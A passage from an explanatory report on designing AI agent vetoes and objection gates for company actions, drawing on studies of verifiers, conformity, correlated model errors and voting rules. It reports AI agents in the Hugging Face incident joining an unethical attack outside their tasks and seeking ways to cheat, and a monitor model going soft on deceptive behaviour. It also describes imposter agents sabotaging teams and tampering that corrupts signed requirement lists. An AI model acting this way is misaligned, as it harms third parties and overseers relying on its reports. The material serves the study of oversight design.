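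The main experiment had 1,440 runs with Qwen3-8B, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Under attack, 69.4% of runs with structured data ended in a decision that broke one of the user's requirements, compared with 9.0% of runs with signed lists. Later runs added two other models and tested interference before the software signs the list.

| Model | No interference | Tampering after signing | Tampering before signing |
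|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

The percentages show how often a system with signed lists went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement. Signing completely prevented such decisions under later tampering, but the system refused to act in nearly all of those runs. Signing gave no protection against earlier tampering. Every bad decision in the last column followed from a corrupted list whose signatures were all valid.

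Systems also lost requirements when nobody interfered. Qwen recorded the requirement under test correctly in only 80.9% of its lists. When the researchers supplied correct lists, none of its decisions broke a requirement. For the other two models, signed lists did slightly worse than structured data when nobody interfered (11.1% against 2.8%, and 16.7% against 8.3%). The researchers didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

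So a company can't assume that a properly signed approval matches the original request. But the same experiment gives some support for not having the gate read objections and decide who is right. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code caught 48, while a language model with the same information caught 36 and raised more false alarms. A better model or prompt might narrow the gap.

Chen and colleagues then tried an automatic check that compared the list with the original request before signing. On the recorded runs, it blocked all the bad decisions that had followed from early tampering, but it also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. Only 4 of the 22 ordinary requests it refused for Qwen would have succeeded; 7 would have led to bad decisions and 11 to no decision. The researchers had written parts of the check with those attacks in mind,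 so it would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones.

### Reading the reasons before or after the action

A compromise is to have the gate ignore the wording of an objection but make sure that people read it. The gate acts on a formal veto with a reason code, as described earlier, and someone reads the full explanation if there is an appeal and when the company revises its rules. If several explanations mention accounts that differ from the one in the supplier's contract, the company can have a program compare the two accounts before every payment. Catching this kind of fraud then no longer depends on a reviewer noticing it or describing it persuasively.

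These experiments support parts of the arrangement, but none tested all of it. Code handled clear cases well in the Santander study, and it caught more violations than a model did in the signed-list study. Both results depended on somebody reading and thinking about reasons beforehand, then putting the right requirements into a form that code could check.

The main drawback is delay. Suppose a new kind of fraud happens once a month, costs the company $900 each time, and takes two months to turn into a rule. The company loses about $1,800 before the rule is in place, which is tolerable. But if the first case could cost $99,900 and close the company, the rule would come too late to help.

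The arrangement can also ignore a good reason from an agent with little power. The formatting agent might notice that an invoice has the same number as one the company paid last week. Its objections to payments are only recorded, so the company pays twice. One remedy is to let any agent choose from a list of claims that a program can verify, such as "duplicate invoice number". The gate holds the payment only if the program finds the duplicate in the accounts, so the decision depends on the substance of the objection rather than its wording. Ali's evidence gate worked on a similar principle, and the Santander reviewers' demand for checkable objections had the same purpose.

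A system should not use the middle course for every class of action, because waiting for a reader does much more harm in some classes than in others.

| Action | Who reads the reasons | When |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an internal report | The agent writing it | Immediately, with freedom to ignore them |
| Correct a record, pay salaries, or pay a new supplier up to $10,000 | An authorised person | During a hold or appeal, and when revising the rules |
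| Pay a new supplier more than $10,000, delete records, or loosen an approval rule | The people who must sign | Before they sign |

The compromise works best for the actions in the middle row. They happen often enough for the company to learn from them, and one mistake won't ruin it. A draft doesn't need the extra procedure, since a persuasive but wrong comment on a draft does little damage.

For the actions in the last row, the gate can still ignore wording and count signatures. The reasons affect the result by influencing the people who sign, who can ask questions and check the answers. Those people can also be fooled, so they should see the original request and supporting documents as well as the objection. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that a person confirm the requirements, alongside their original wording, before the software approves anything irreversible, though they haven't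 tested this.

### How to compare the three designs

A direct comparison would give the same cases to a gate that uses only formal signals, a model that reads the objections and decides, and a formal gate whose rules people revise after reading the reasons. The paired tasks from Zhu and colleagues are a useful starting point, but their agents saw identical evidence in the true and false versions, so no honest reason could have distinguished them. Reviewers in the new comparison would need documents that differ between versions, such as a contract that matches the invoice in only one version.

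The experiment could run as follows:

1. Researchers create pairs of payments, one sound and one fraudulent, that differ only in the documents the reviewers can check.
2. They collect the reviewers' signals and reasons once, then replay them to all three designs, so that only the design varies.
3. They replace some of the reasons with well-written false ones, badly written true ones or blanks, and leave the signals unchanged.
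4. They run the payments in batches. For the third design, people read the reasons after each batch and revise the rules, and only later batches count towards its score.
5. They repeat the experiment with live reviewers who know which design they face, since agents may write differently when their wording can change the result.

All three designs should get the same amount of human time. Otherwise the third might win simply because people worked on it. The later batches should include new kinds of fraud, or the revised rules would have an unfair advantage. The researchers should record the frauds paid, the sound payments stopped, the length of the delays and the hours people spent.

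If one design misses 10% of frauds and another misses 5%, two independent samples would need about 435 frauds each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer might be enough here, because every design is tested on the same payments. The researchers should also use several models, given how much the results varied between models in the signed-list study.

The most useful result would be the share of misleading reasons above which the model that reads objections does worse than the formal gate. In the invented example at the start, that share was about 8%. A company could then audit a sample of its own reviewers' reasons to see whether its share of misleading ones is higher or lower. None of the three designs would help much, though, if the reviewers objected to sound payments as often as to fraudulent ones.

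## Do the objections of AI agents carry information?

Suppose the company replaced its security reviewer with a coin flip and objected to a payment whenever the coin came up heads. It would catch about half of all frauds but also object to about half of all honest payments, so an objection would not change the estimated chance that a payment was fraudulent.

Every arrangement described so far depends on agents objecting more often to bad actions than to good ones. Otherwise, a hold just sends someone to check actions picked at random, and a record of objections doesn't help an auditor find the bad ones. Similarly, an approval without objections is reassuring only if agents that see a problem say so.

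### How much one objection is worth

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a reviewer objects to bad actions divided by the rate at which it objects to sound ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a problem by this ratio:

odds after the objection = odds before × *P*(objection | bad) / *P*(objection | sound)

The coin has a ratio of 1. The security reviewer in the earlier example objected to 60% of frauds and 5% of honest suppliers, a ratio of 12, but those rates were invented.

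Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured how often an automatic verifier rejected correct and invalid outcomes. Six models handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as returns and changes to orders. After each episode, the verifier read the end of the conversation and decided whether to reject the result. A hidden scoring program determined which outcomes were correct. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid outcomes (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), so it was about 3.5 times as likely to reject an invalid outcome as a correct one.

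Suppose 5% of the company's actions are errors. Out of 1,000 actions, a verifier with these rates would reject 30 of the 50 errors and 165 of the 950 sound actions. A rejection therefore raises the probability that an action is an error from 5% to about 15%.

A 15% chance of error is above the 10% threshold derived earlier for stopping a supplier payment, but far below the 50% threshold for a draft report. If the company can hold the payment while it checks by phone, it should do that instead of blocking it. The verifier's decision affects the choice between paying and blocking only if the chance of error was between about 3% and 19% beforehand. Below that range, the company should pay even if the verifier rejects the payment. Above it, the company should block the payment even if the verifier accepts it.

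If the episodes were independent, the ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.2 to 5.5, which would put the chance of error after a rejection between 10% and 23%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 16 tasks recur throughout the data. In a small pilot with airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of invalid outcomes (25 of 41), but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones. That is a ratio of about 1.5, which raises a 5% chance of error only to 7%. The sample is too small to rule out that the verifier was no better than the coin.

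A better-equipped reviewer might do better, because each verifier used the same model as the agent it checked, read at most the last eight messages, and couldn't access the shop's database. By the same calculation, the four-vote rule that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback for faulty programs had a ratio of nearly 7. Nobody can calculate a ratio for the critics in the Isotopes system, because the company couldn't count the sound work those critics rejected.

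Checking finished work is also only a proxy for objecting beforehand. The verifier could read the agent's account of what it had done, while a reviewer of a proposed payment has to predict what will happen. But a reviewer who objects in advance can ask for more documents and still prevent the harm, whereas any mistaken refund had already gone out by the time the verifier rejected a result.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the verifier's value. They assumed a loss of either $2 or $200 for each invalid result the system accepted, but no cost for withholding correct results. Their estimates therefore favour the verifier, especially for work where a false block is expensive.

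### When an agent gives way to the majority

The verifier worked alone, but an agent in a group may notice a problem and still go along with the others. *Silent Dissent* tested what happens inside a model when it does this, using questions with an unstated middle step. One question is about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", the agent has to work out that the building is in Spain, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain.

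The agent first answers alone. Three scripted agents then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. Just as it begins its second answer, the researchers examine its internal state with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the model is ready to produce. They check whether the lens ranks Spain among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary more often than an unrelated country. A score of 0 means it doesn't, and a score of 1 means Spain is always in the top 100 and the unrelated country never is.

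The table shows how often agents gave in and the average score of those that did. For the last two columns, the researchers hid the agent's first answer from it before it answered again.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
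| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

So the premise often remained when an agent gave in, though that isn't evidence of private belief. The scores when the first answer was hidden suggest that a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone, even if it then gives a different answer.

A stronger test is whether the premise can still change the answer. When the researchers strengthened the premise inside the model, the original answer returned in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one. Strengthening an unrelated premise restored it in 8% and 9% of cases. Neither Gemma nor Llama showed this response to the premise. These tests were exploratory, and the researchers chose the best strength after seeing the results.

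A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator simply ordered agents to give a particular answer, the original premise almost disappeared in three of the four models, although nobody had persuaded the agents of anything. Llama's score of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that its agents changed their minds.

The company can't easily recover lost objections by inspecting its models, either. The researchers also let copies of each model debate freely, then compared the agents' stated answers with the answers their internal states favoured. In the first round, the majority stated answer was at least as accurate as the majority internal answer for every model. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated majority was correct 76% of the time and the internal majority 71%.

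### Do agents drop only their bad objections?

Giving way would do little harm if agents did it only when they were wrong. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) provides data on this from chess. Four agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose one of up to four moves supplied by a chess engine. Each agent analysed one move, read the others' analyses, recommended a move and then voted. The engine's scores showed which move was best.

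In some games, an overseer, a separate and much smaller model, estimated the probability that each agent was an imposter trying to sabotage the team. The other agents read text containing these estimates before voting. With the text, 71% of dissenters switched to the majority's move (218 of 307), compared with 40% without it (165 of 415). Among dissenters who had recommended the best move, 66% switched with the text (71 of 107) and 39% without it (66 of 169).

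Subtracting those figures from the totals gives rates of 74% with the text and 40% without it for dissenters who had not recommended the best move. Dissenters who were right were therefore hardly more persistent than the others. The text made dissent much rarer but no more reliable, since about 40% of those who held out were right with or without it.

The wording probably explains part of the effect. The text included an instruction to prefer the move supported by the analysts the overseer trusted, and when the overseer suspected nobody, this meant following the majority. Some agents also treated a low probability of deceit as proof that their teammates were good at chess. The researchers later removed the instruction in games with an imposter, and the team's results didn't improve. They didn't report how often dissenters gave way in those games, so it's unclear how much of the 71% was due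 to the instruction.

This result comes from one model playing one game, and the lost objections did the team little harm because a lone dissenter would have been outvoted anyway. Losing an objection would matter far more at the company, where a single objection can hold a payment.

### When three objections count as little more than one

Suppose three reviewers, each with the retail verifier's error rates, object to the same payment. If they make their mistakes independently, the company can cube the likelihood ratio for one objection, which gives about 42. A 5% chance that the payment is wrong then rises to 69%, high enough to stop even a draft report. But if two of the reviewers just repeat the third's signal, the chance is 15%, the same as after one objection.

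Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. A simple model assumes that each additional reviewer repeats the first one's signal with probability *r* and otherwise judges independently. Each additional objection then multiplies the odds by

(*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*) / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *h* is the rate of objections to bad actions (61%) and *f* is the rate for sound ones (17%).

| Objections | Chance of error, independent reviewers | Half of signals repeated | 80% of signals repeated |
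|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 69% | 26% | 18% |

The same applies to approvals. Three independent acceptances would lower a 5% chance of error to about 0.6%, which is below the earlier 1% threshold for deleting the accounts. If 80% of signals were repeated, the chance would fall only to 2%, and the deletion should not go ahead.

Several studies suggest that models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even on questions that both got wrong. On such questions, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so using better models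 may improve each reviewer but reduce the benefit of adding a second.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a correct minority was outvoted on at least 14% of them. The 98.4% isn't much evidence of hidden expertise, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

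These percentages don't translate directly into a value for *r*. A reviewer can only approve or object, so two reviewers that are both wrong about a payment always send the same signal. The relevant quantity is how often they are wrong about the same payments. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this as the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong.

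The company could apply this measure to its reviewers. Suppose two of them each miss 10 of 100 known frauds, and eight of those are the same. Then 12 frauds are missed by at least one reviewer and eight by both, so the measure is 8 out of 12, or 67%. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about one miss out of 19, or 5%.

### Objections in the Hugging Face incident

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking an OpenAI security test in July 2026. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the messages and transcripts for METR. Of 533 agents already on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned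 tasks, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Hundreds of other agents carried on the attack, so its refusal didn't amount to a veto. The small share of agents that didn't quickly join may include others that objected, but some may have been busy with something else.

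The agents used conventions for holding, vetoing and stopping work to manage shared infrastructure and avoid interfering with each other, but these didn't always prevent conflicts. Having a veto signal therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will use it against something the whole group wants.

The size of the group also wasn't much evidence about the merits of the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, so hundreds of agents going along may have been closer to one judgement repeated hundreds of times. If nine in ten agents stay silent even when they recognise a problem, one agent's silence lowers the chance of a problem only from 5% to about 4.5%, assuming agents never object to sound actions.

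The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The agents on the board had often received impossible tasks by mistake and had looked for ways to cheat. One researcher also noted that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in some settings. Most importantly, nobody had given them the job of objecting. An agent assigned to review security might speak up more often.

Even agents assigned to review weren't very critical, though. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse transcripts too long for people to read in full. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the behaviour. The company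 could see the same effect if its security reviewer reads a payment request together with two colleagues' approvals.

### How to get better objections

Telling agents to be more suspicious is the easiest remedy, but it can make results worse. In the chess games, warning agents that one teammate might be an imposter lowered the average final score from +271 to +159 (100 points equal one pawn) when there was no imposter. Agents accused honest teammates and occasionally themselves. Against the strongest imposters, the warning raised the average from −59 to +246. On these figures, the warning improves the overall average only if an imposter is present in more than about 27% of games. This estimate is rough because each condition had only 20 games and the imposters worked under slightly different rules in the two sets.

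#### Independent judgement before discussion

Collecting each reviewer's signal before it sees anyone else's, as suggested earlier, may work better if the reviewer can still see its own signal during the discussion. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its first answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't. Two other models also gave in less often when they could see their first answers, but Llama gave in more often. The company should therefore test this on its own models.

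The gate also needs a rule for withdrawn objections. In chess, dissenters who were right gave way about as often as those who were wrong, so giving way was almost no evidence that a dissenter's original recommendation was mistaken. If payment reviewers behave similarly, the gate should keep holding the payment until the withdrawal comes with a completed check, such as a phone call to the supplier.

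Discussion is still useful. In the chess games without an imposter, it changed the team's leading choice on 72 of 314 turns, and 46 of those changes were to a better move. The four agents together also outplayed a single agent. The company could get some of this benefit by letting agents add objections freely during discussion but requiring evidence to remove them. It would then have to accept more false blocks, since some new objections will be wrong.

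#### Different models and different evidence

Using reviewers from different model families should help somewhat, because models with shared characteristics make more of the same errors, but it won't make the reviewers independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both were usually confident in it. The comparison was exploratory, and at least one of its results wasn't statistically significant, but it is a good reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that they are right.

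Low correlation between reviewers' errors isn't valuable by itself, either. The coin's errors are unrelated to anyone else's, but adding it to the panel would achieve nothing. The company should choose the reviewers whose combined objections best separate bad payments from sound ones.

Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than giving them different models. One could compare the invoice with the contract, another could check the bank's records, and a third could look at earlier orders. A second copy of the retail verifier would probably miss many of the same errors if it read the same eight messages, but it could catch some of them if it had access to the database. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but the Colombian study concludes that improvements must come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, since consensus didn't produce them.

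#### Private objections

A private channel lets a reviewer object without other agents arguing back or an attacker learning how it was detected. The chess study offers some indirect support. In games with the strongest imposters, the team's median score was +30.5 when the overseer showed its suspicions to the agents, and +262 when it silently excluded a suspected agent for the rest of the game. The latter was slightly above the score without any imposter.

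Secrecy alone doesn't explain the improvement, because silently discarding a suspected agent's contribution for only one turn produced a median of −171.5. In the successful version, the same agent was the imposter throughout the game, so the overseer needed to catch it only once. The experiment kept the overseer's suspicions private but didn't test whether agents would object more often or more accurately in private.

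Keeping a reviewer's objection private from its colleagues probably won't prevent conformity if the reviewer has already read their opinions. *Silent Dissent* cites research suggesting that part of what looks like conformity in language models occurs even when claims aren't attributed to anyone. A model may adopt a claim simply because it appears in the text the model was given.

#### Testing a reviewer before giving it a veto

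The company can measure all of this by running its reviewers on past or planted cases with known outcomes. A reviewer that objected to 61 of 100 bad payments and 17 of 100 sound ones would have a ratio of about 3.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 5.7. Adding 300 sound payments, which are easy to find in the company's own records, would narrow the interval to about 2.7 to 4.7 if the rate of false objections stayed the same. The reviewers should face the same discussion, text and time pressure in the test as they will at work, because a reviewer that objects reliably when alone may stop objecting once it sees two approvals.

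## What vetoes cost and how they can be misused

Giving several reviewers a veto can block many sound actions even when each reviewer is rarely wrong. If six reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound actions, and their errors are independent, together they would block more than a quarter of sound actions.

If *n* reviewers each object to a sound action with probability *f*, independently of one another, the action gets past all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The share of sound actions they block is therefore

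1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If any one of six reviewers can veto an action, and each independently objects to 5% of sound actions, together they would block 26.5% of them. Three reviewers with the retail verifier's rate of 17.4% would block about 44%. For six veto-holders to block no more than 5% of sound actions in total, each could wrongly object to only about 0.85% of them.

False blocks also add up over the steps of a job. If three reviewers check each of ten sound steps, and each reviewer independently blocks 5% of sound steps by mistake, the chance that all ten pass on the first attempt is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The agent can often retry, but in the Isotopes system, retries used more than a third of the credits that customers spent on sessions with a rejection.

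Real reviewers may object much more often than 5% of the time. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, none of the six proposals passed under the unanimity rule. If six reviewers voted independently, each would have to reject about 31% of proposals to create an even chance that all six proposals would fail. Nobody knows how many of the objections were wrong.

### Shared errors and second objections

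Reviewers who make the same errors block fewer sound actions between them. If all six always objected to the same sound actions, they would block only 5% of them. But they would probably miss the same harmful actions too, so the company would be paying for six reviewers that protect it no better than one.

The company could instead require two objections to stop an action. The table covers three reviewers with the retail verifier's error rates, some of whom repeat the first reviewer's signal, as in the earlier model.

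| Reviewers | Objections needed | Sound actions blocked | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One | 44% | 6% |
| Independent | Two | 8% | 34% |
| 80% of signals repeated | One | 23% | 30% |
| 80% of signals repeated | Two | 17% | 39% |

If 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful, independent reviewers with individual vetoes would block 414 sound actions and let three harmful ones through. Requiring two objections would reduce the false blocks to 76 but let 17 harmful actions through. Requiring two is better unless a harmful action is more than about 24 times as bad as a false block. Based on the earlier figures, the company should require two objections for a supplier payment, where a harmful action is 9 times as bad, and only one for deleting the accounts, where it is 99 times as bad.

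This assumes that all three reviewers are judging the same thing. If only the security reviewer can recognise a fraud, the second objection will never come, and the rule will just remove that reviewer's veto.

### Who decides what the group votes on?

A correct veto can also leave everyone worse off than necessary. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a single plan for a vote. If the vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

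In one game under unanimity, the second representative publicly asked for plan 1, but the proposer offered plan 2.

| Plan | Proposer | Party making the request | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

The second representative blocked plan 2 with a no vote because its group would have lost nine points. That was the right vote for its group, but the fallback left the three groups 56 points worse off in total than plan 2 would have. Plans 1 and 4 would have benefited everyone, but the proposer put neither to a vote.

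Ali first compared voting rules with GPT-4.1. In each of the twelve games that involved a conflict, exactly one of the eight plans would benefit all three groups. Each game had two versions under each rule, one showing only the plans the representatives had suggested and one also showing their messages. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 final offers, and each of these made at least one group lose points. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited all three groups.

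If the 15 harmful deals had needed all three votes, the votes actually cast would have blocked every one. But the veto didn't get the models to look for a better plan. Under unanimity, the proposer offered the compromise in only two of the 24 cases, and the other representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers.

Ali then tested whether a proposer would do better with a simple summary of the payoffs. Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games, each with four plans like those in the table. In every game, the representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Two copies of the proposer received the same request and a reminder that the offer needed three votes, but one copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan.

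The groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 6 games without these counts and 31 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 18.8 to 58.5). In an earlier set of 60 games, agreements rose from 1 to 37, but only the proposer with the counts had received the reminder, so the counts may not explain the whole difference.

In the later games, the voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the representative facing a loss vetoed all 83 that would have harmed its group. The veto protected the potential loser, but the proposer's control of the agenda kept better offers from reaching a vote. Even the result with counts was only about as good as picking a plan at random, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

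A voting record would make the objector look responsible for these failures, so the company should log what the objector asked for as well as its veto. It could also require the proposer to submit the requested version next. This would have put a mutually beneficial plan to a vote in all 60 games, though Ali didn't test it. The rule should cover only requests that add a check to the same payment, such as a phone call before the money goes out, so that the security reviewer can't use it to choose suppliers.

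These games were much simpler than most real decisions. The proposer made one final offer, and the same model played all three roles. The payoffs were also known, so voters could see exactly what their own group would gain or lose, whereas a payment reviewer has to guess whether the supplier is a fraud.

### How one agent can stall a group without a veto

Agents can also fail to agree when they have no conflicting interests. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50, and no agent gained anything if a particular number won. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a reason, read one another's messages, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

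Without any faulty agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

The researchers then added one to four disruptive agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each group size. Success collapsed with just one disruptive agent. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

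A single disruptive agent had no formal veto. In a group of nine, six votes were enough to stop, so the eight honest agents could have stopped without it. But to succeed, the honest agents had to agree on a number, and the disruptive one could keep suggesting others. Taking away a faulty reviewer's veto may therefore not be enough if it can still message the group, and the company might also have to remove it from the discussion.

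These were small models from one family, tested against one disruption strategy. Stronger models may agree more easily. The company also has less need for an open-ended search for agreement, because its gate can count votes on a fixed proposal and apply a deadline.

### The Polish liberum veto

The best-known example of a single member's power to block decisions is the *liberum veto* in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Local assemblies of nobles sent envoys with instructions, and the Sejm's decisions had to be unanimous. By the later 17th century, one envoy's objection could end a session and cancel everything already passed in it.

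A session in 1652 set the precedent. According to Teologia Polityczna, a Polish publisher, an envoy named Siciński objected to extending the session and left the chamber. The speaker suspended the debate, hoping Siciński would return and withdraw his veto, but nobody could find him. After nearly two days, the speaker closed the session without any resolutions. An AI reviewer that objects and then crashes would likewise leave the company with an objection that the reviewer can't withdraw.

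Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no legislation, and the veto broke up 32 of these. The false-block formula helps explain why a large chamber is vulnerable. If each of 150 members has a 0.5% chance of breaking up a session, 53% of sessions will fail. Also, anyone who wanted a session to fail had to win over only one member.

Foreign governments took advantage of this. *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski, 2021) describes how French diplomats worked for several years on the principle that every Sejm under the Saxon kings should fail. Russia broke up the session of 1744, which was considering a larger army and administrative reforms. Envoys also served private interests. In 1754, the Czartoryski family broke up a session because it feared losing its share of some disputed estates. Only one session under Augustus III, who reigned until 1763, passed any laws.

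Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the veto. A doctoral dissertation, *The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"* (2012), argues that nobles first embraced it to defend their liberty against a king seeking more power, but that their opponents soon copied the tactic for selfish ends, which led to gridlock. Perłakowski objects to the older picture of the Sejm as simply corrupt and paralysed, and notes that the veto also supported free speech. In his view, *liberum rumpo*, the right to break up debates, was the greater danger because it prevented envoys from even reading and discussing proposals.

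Robert Frost, a historian at Aberdeen, accepts that the crisis was real. But in *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?* (University of Oxford), he argues that the veto was no more absurd than the filibuster in the US Congress, and that the Sejm eventually reformed itself in 1791.

The veto probably wasn't the only thing preventing reform. Russia sent a 60,000-strong corps to support its candidate for the Polish throne in 1733, so it had other ways to control Poland. Still, the veto made obstructing reform much easier than it would have been by invasion. The 1791 reform that abolished the veto also had to go through a special kind of session in which the veto didn't apply.

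Two of these problems could easily recur in the company's rules. A veto over one payment shouldn't cancel the rest of the batch or stop reviewers from discussing other payments. More seriously, the company's table lets the security reviewer veto any loosening of an approval rule. Removing that reviewer's veto counts as loosening, so a faulty reviewer could block its own removal. The table needs an exception that leaves changes to a reviewer's powers to two authorised humans.

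### Remedies and their prices

Each way of misusing a veto has a remedy, but the remedy can also weaken sound objections.

| Misuse or fault | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out for a favour | Grounds that someone else can check | Sound suspicions without proof lose their force |
| Flooding the company with objections | Limits on number or length | The objector may have none left for a serious case |
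| Keeping an old veto as leverage | Expiry | A sound veto may lapse by accident |
| Blocking everything | Substitution of the reviewer | The new reviewer may miss more harmful actions |
| Repeatedly objecting without good reason | Tracking of error rates | Testing takes time and may encourage silence |

#### Vetoes used to bargain

A veto has bargaining value even when its holder has no real objection. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Güth and van Damme in which one player proposed how to divide money among three players, a second could veto the proposal, and the third had no power. Proposers tried to satisfy the veto-holder, and the powerless player received very little.

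Similarly, the budget reviewer might block a payment until the bookkeeping agent supports an unrelated proposal. Ali's Qwen representatives didn't hold out for concessions. They accepted all 16 mutually beneficial offers that favoured the proposer over the party making the request. But each offer was final, so holding out would have gained them nothing. Agents that negotiate over many rounds might behave differently.

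Vetoes are harder to misuse when parties must give reasons for them and someone outside the dispute checks those reasons. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes experiments in which three parties vote on changes to a shared model. Two parties passed a change that harmed the third under majority voting, while requiring unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct change. One version of the rule let a veto stand only if an independent tester re-measured the disputed cases. This resolved the conflicts and disclosed between 1 and 13 records, but the researchers gave the tester the true answers, and real testers will sometimes be wrong.

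A strict standard of proof also rejects some good judgements. When Ali let Mistral choose whether to replace proposals, the evidence gate blocked 30 improvements. Under the same standard, a payment reviewer who had good reason to distrust an invoice but no document to prove it would be unable to veto the payment.

#### Floods of objections

Objecting used to take some effort, which discouraged frivolous complaints. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that AI chatbots have removed much of that effort for people complaining to British public bodies. One complaint was about 200 pages long. Planning offices already receive so many submissions that the volume works almost like a soft veto. ERR News's *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions* describes an Estonian municipality that cannot proceed with plans until it has responded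 to people's opinions. While it was considering wind farms, it received hundreds of AI-generated questions, and other work stopped.

Too many objections can also hide the sound ones. If 1,000 objections arrive in a week, ten are sound, and the company's staff have time to read 100 chosen at random, they will read only one sound objection on average. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until their decisions become reflexive, so the staff may not give even that one proper attention.

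The simplest limit on vetoes is a quota. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) analyses voting rules that give each voter a budget for excluding options. In the basic version, a third of the voters can exclude roughly a third of the options. Doubling everyone's budget doubles that share.

A monthly quota suits payments less well, because nobody knows in advance how many will be bad. If the security reviewer has five vetoes and frauds arrive at random, averaging three a month, frauds will outnumber its vetoes in about one month in 12. A fraudster who knows the quota could also send five obviously fake invoices first and a more convincing one afterwards. The company should count a veto against the quota only if an appeal overturns it.

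Limits on length have a similar drawback, since a complicated fraud may take several pages to explain. A standard form with separate fields for the payment, the suspected danger and the evidence helps the company group objections that make the same claim and check it once. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) notes that AI makes it easier to submit nearly the same letter many times, but that a single good point can matter more than 100 poor arguments. A company that only counted objections would miss the good point.

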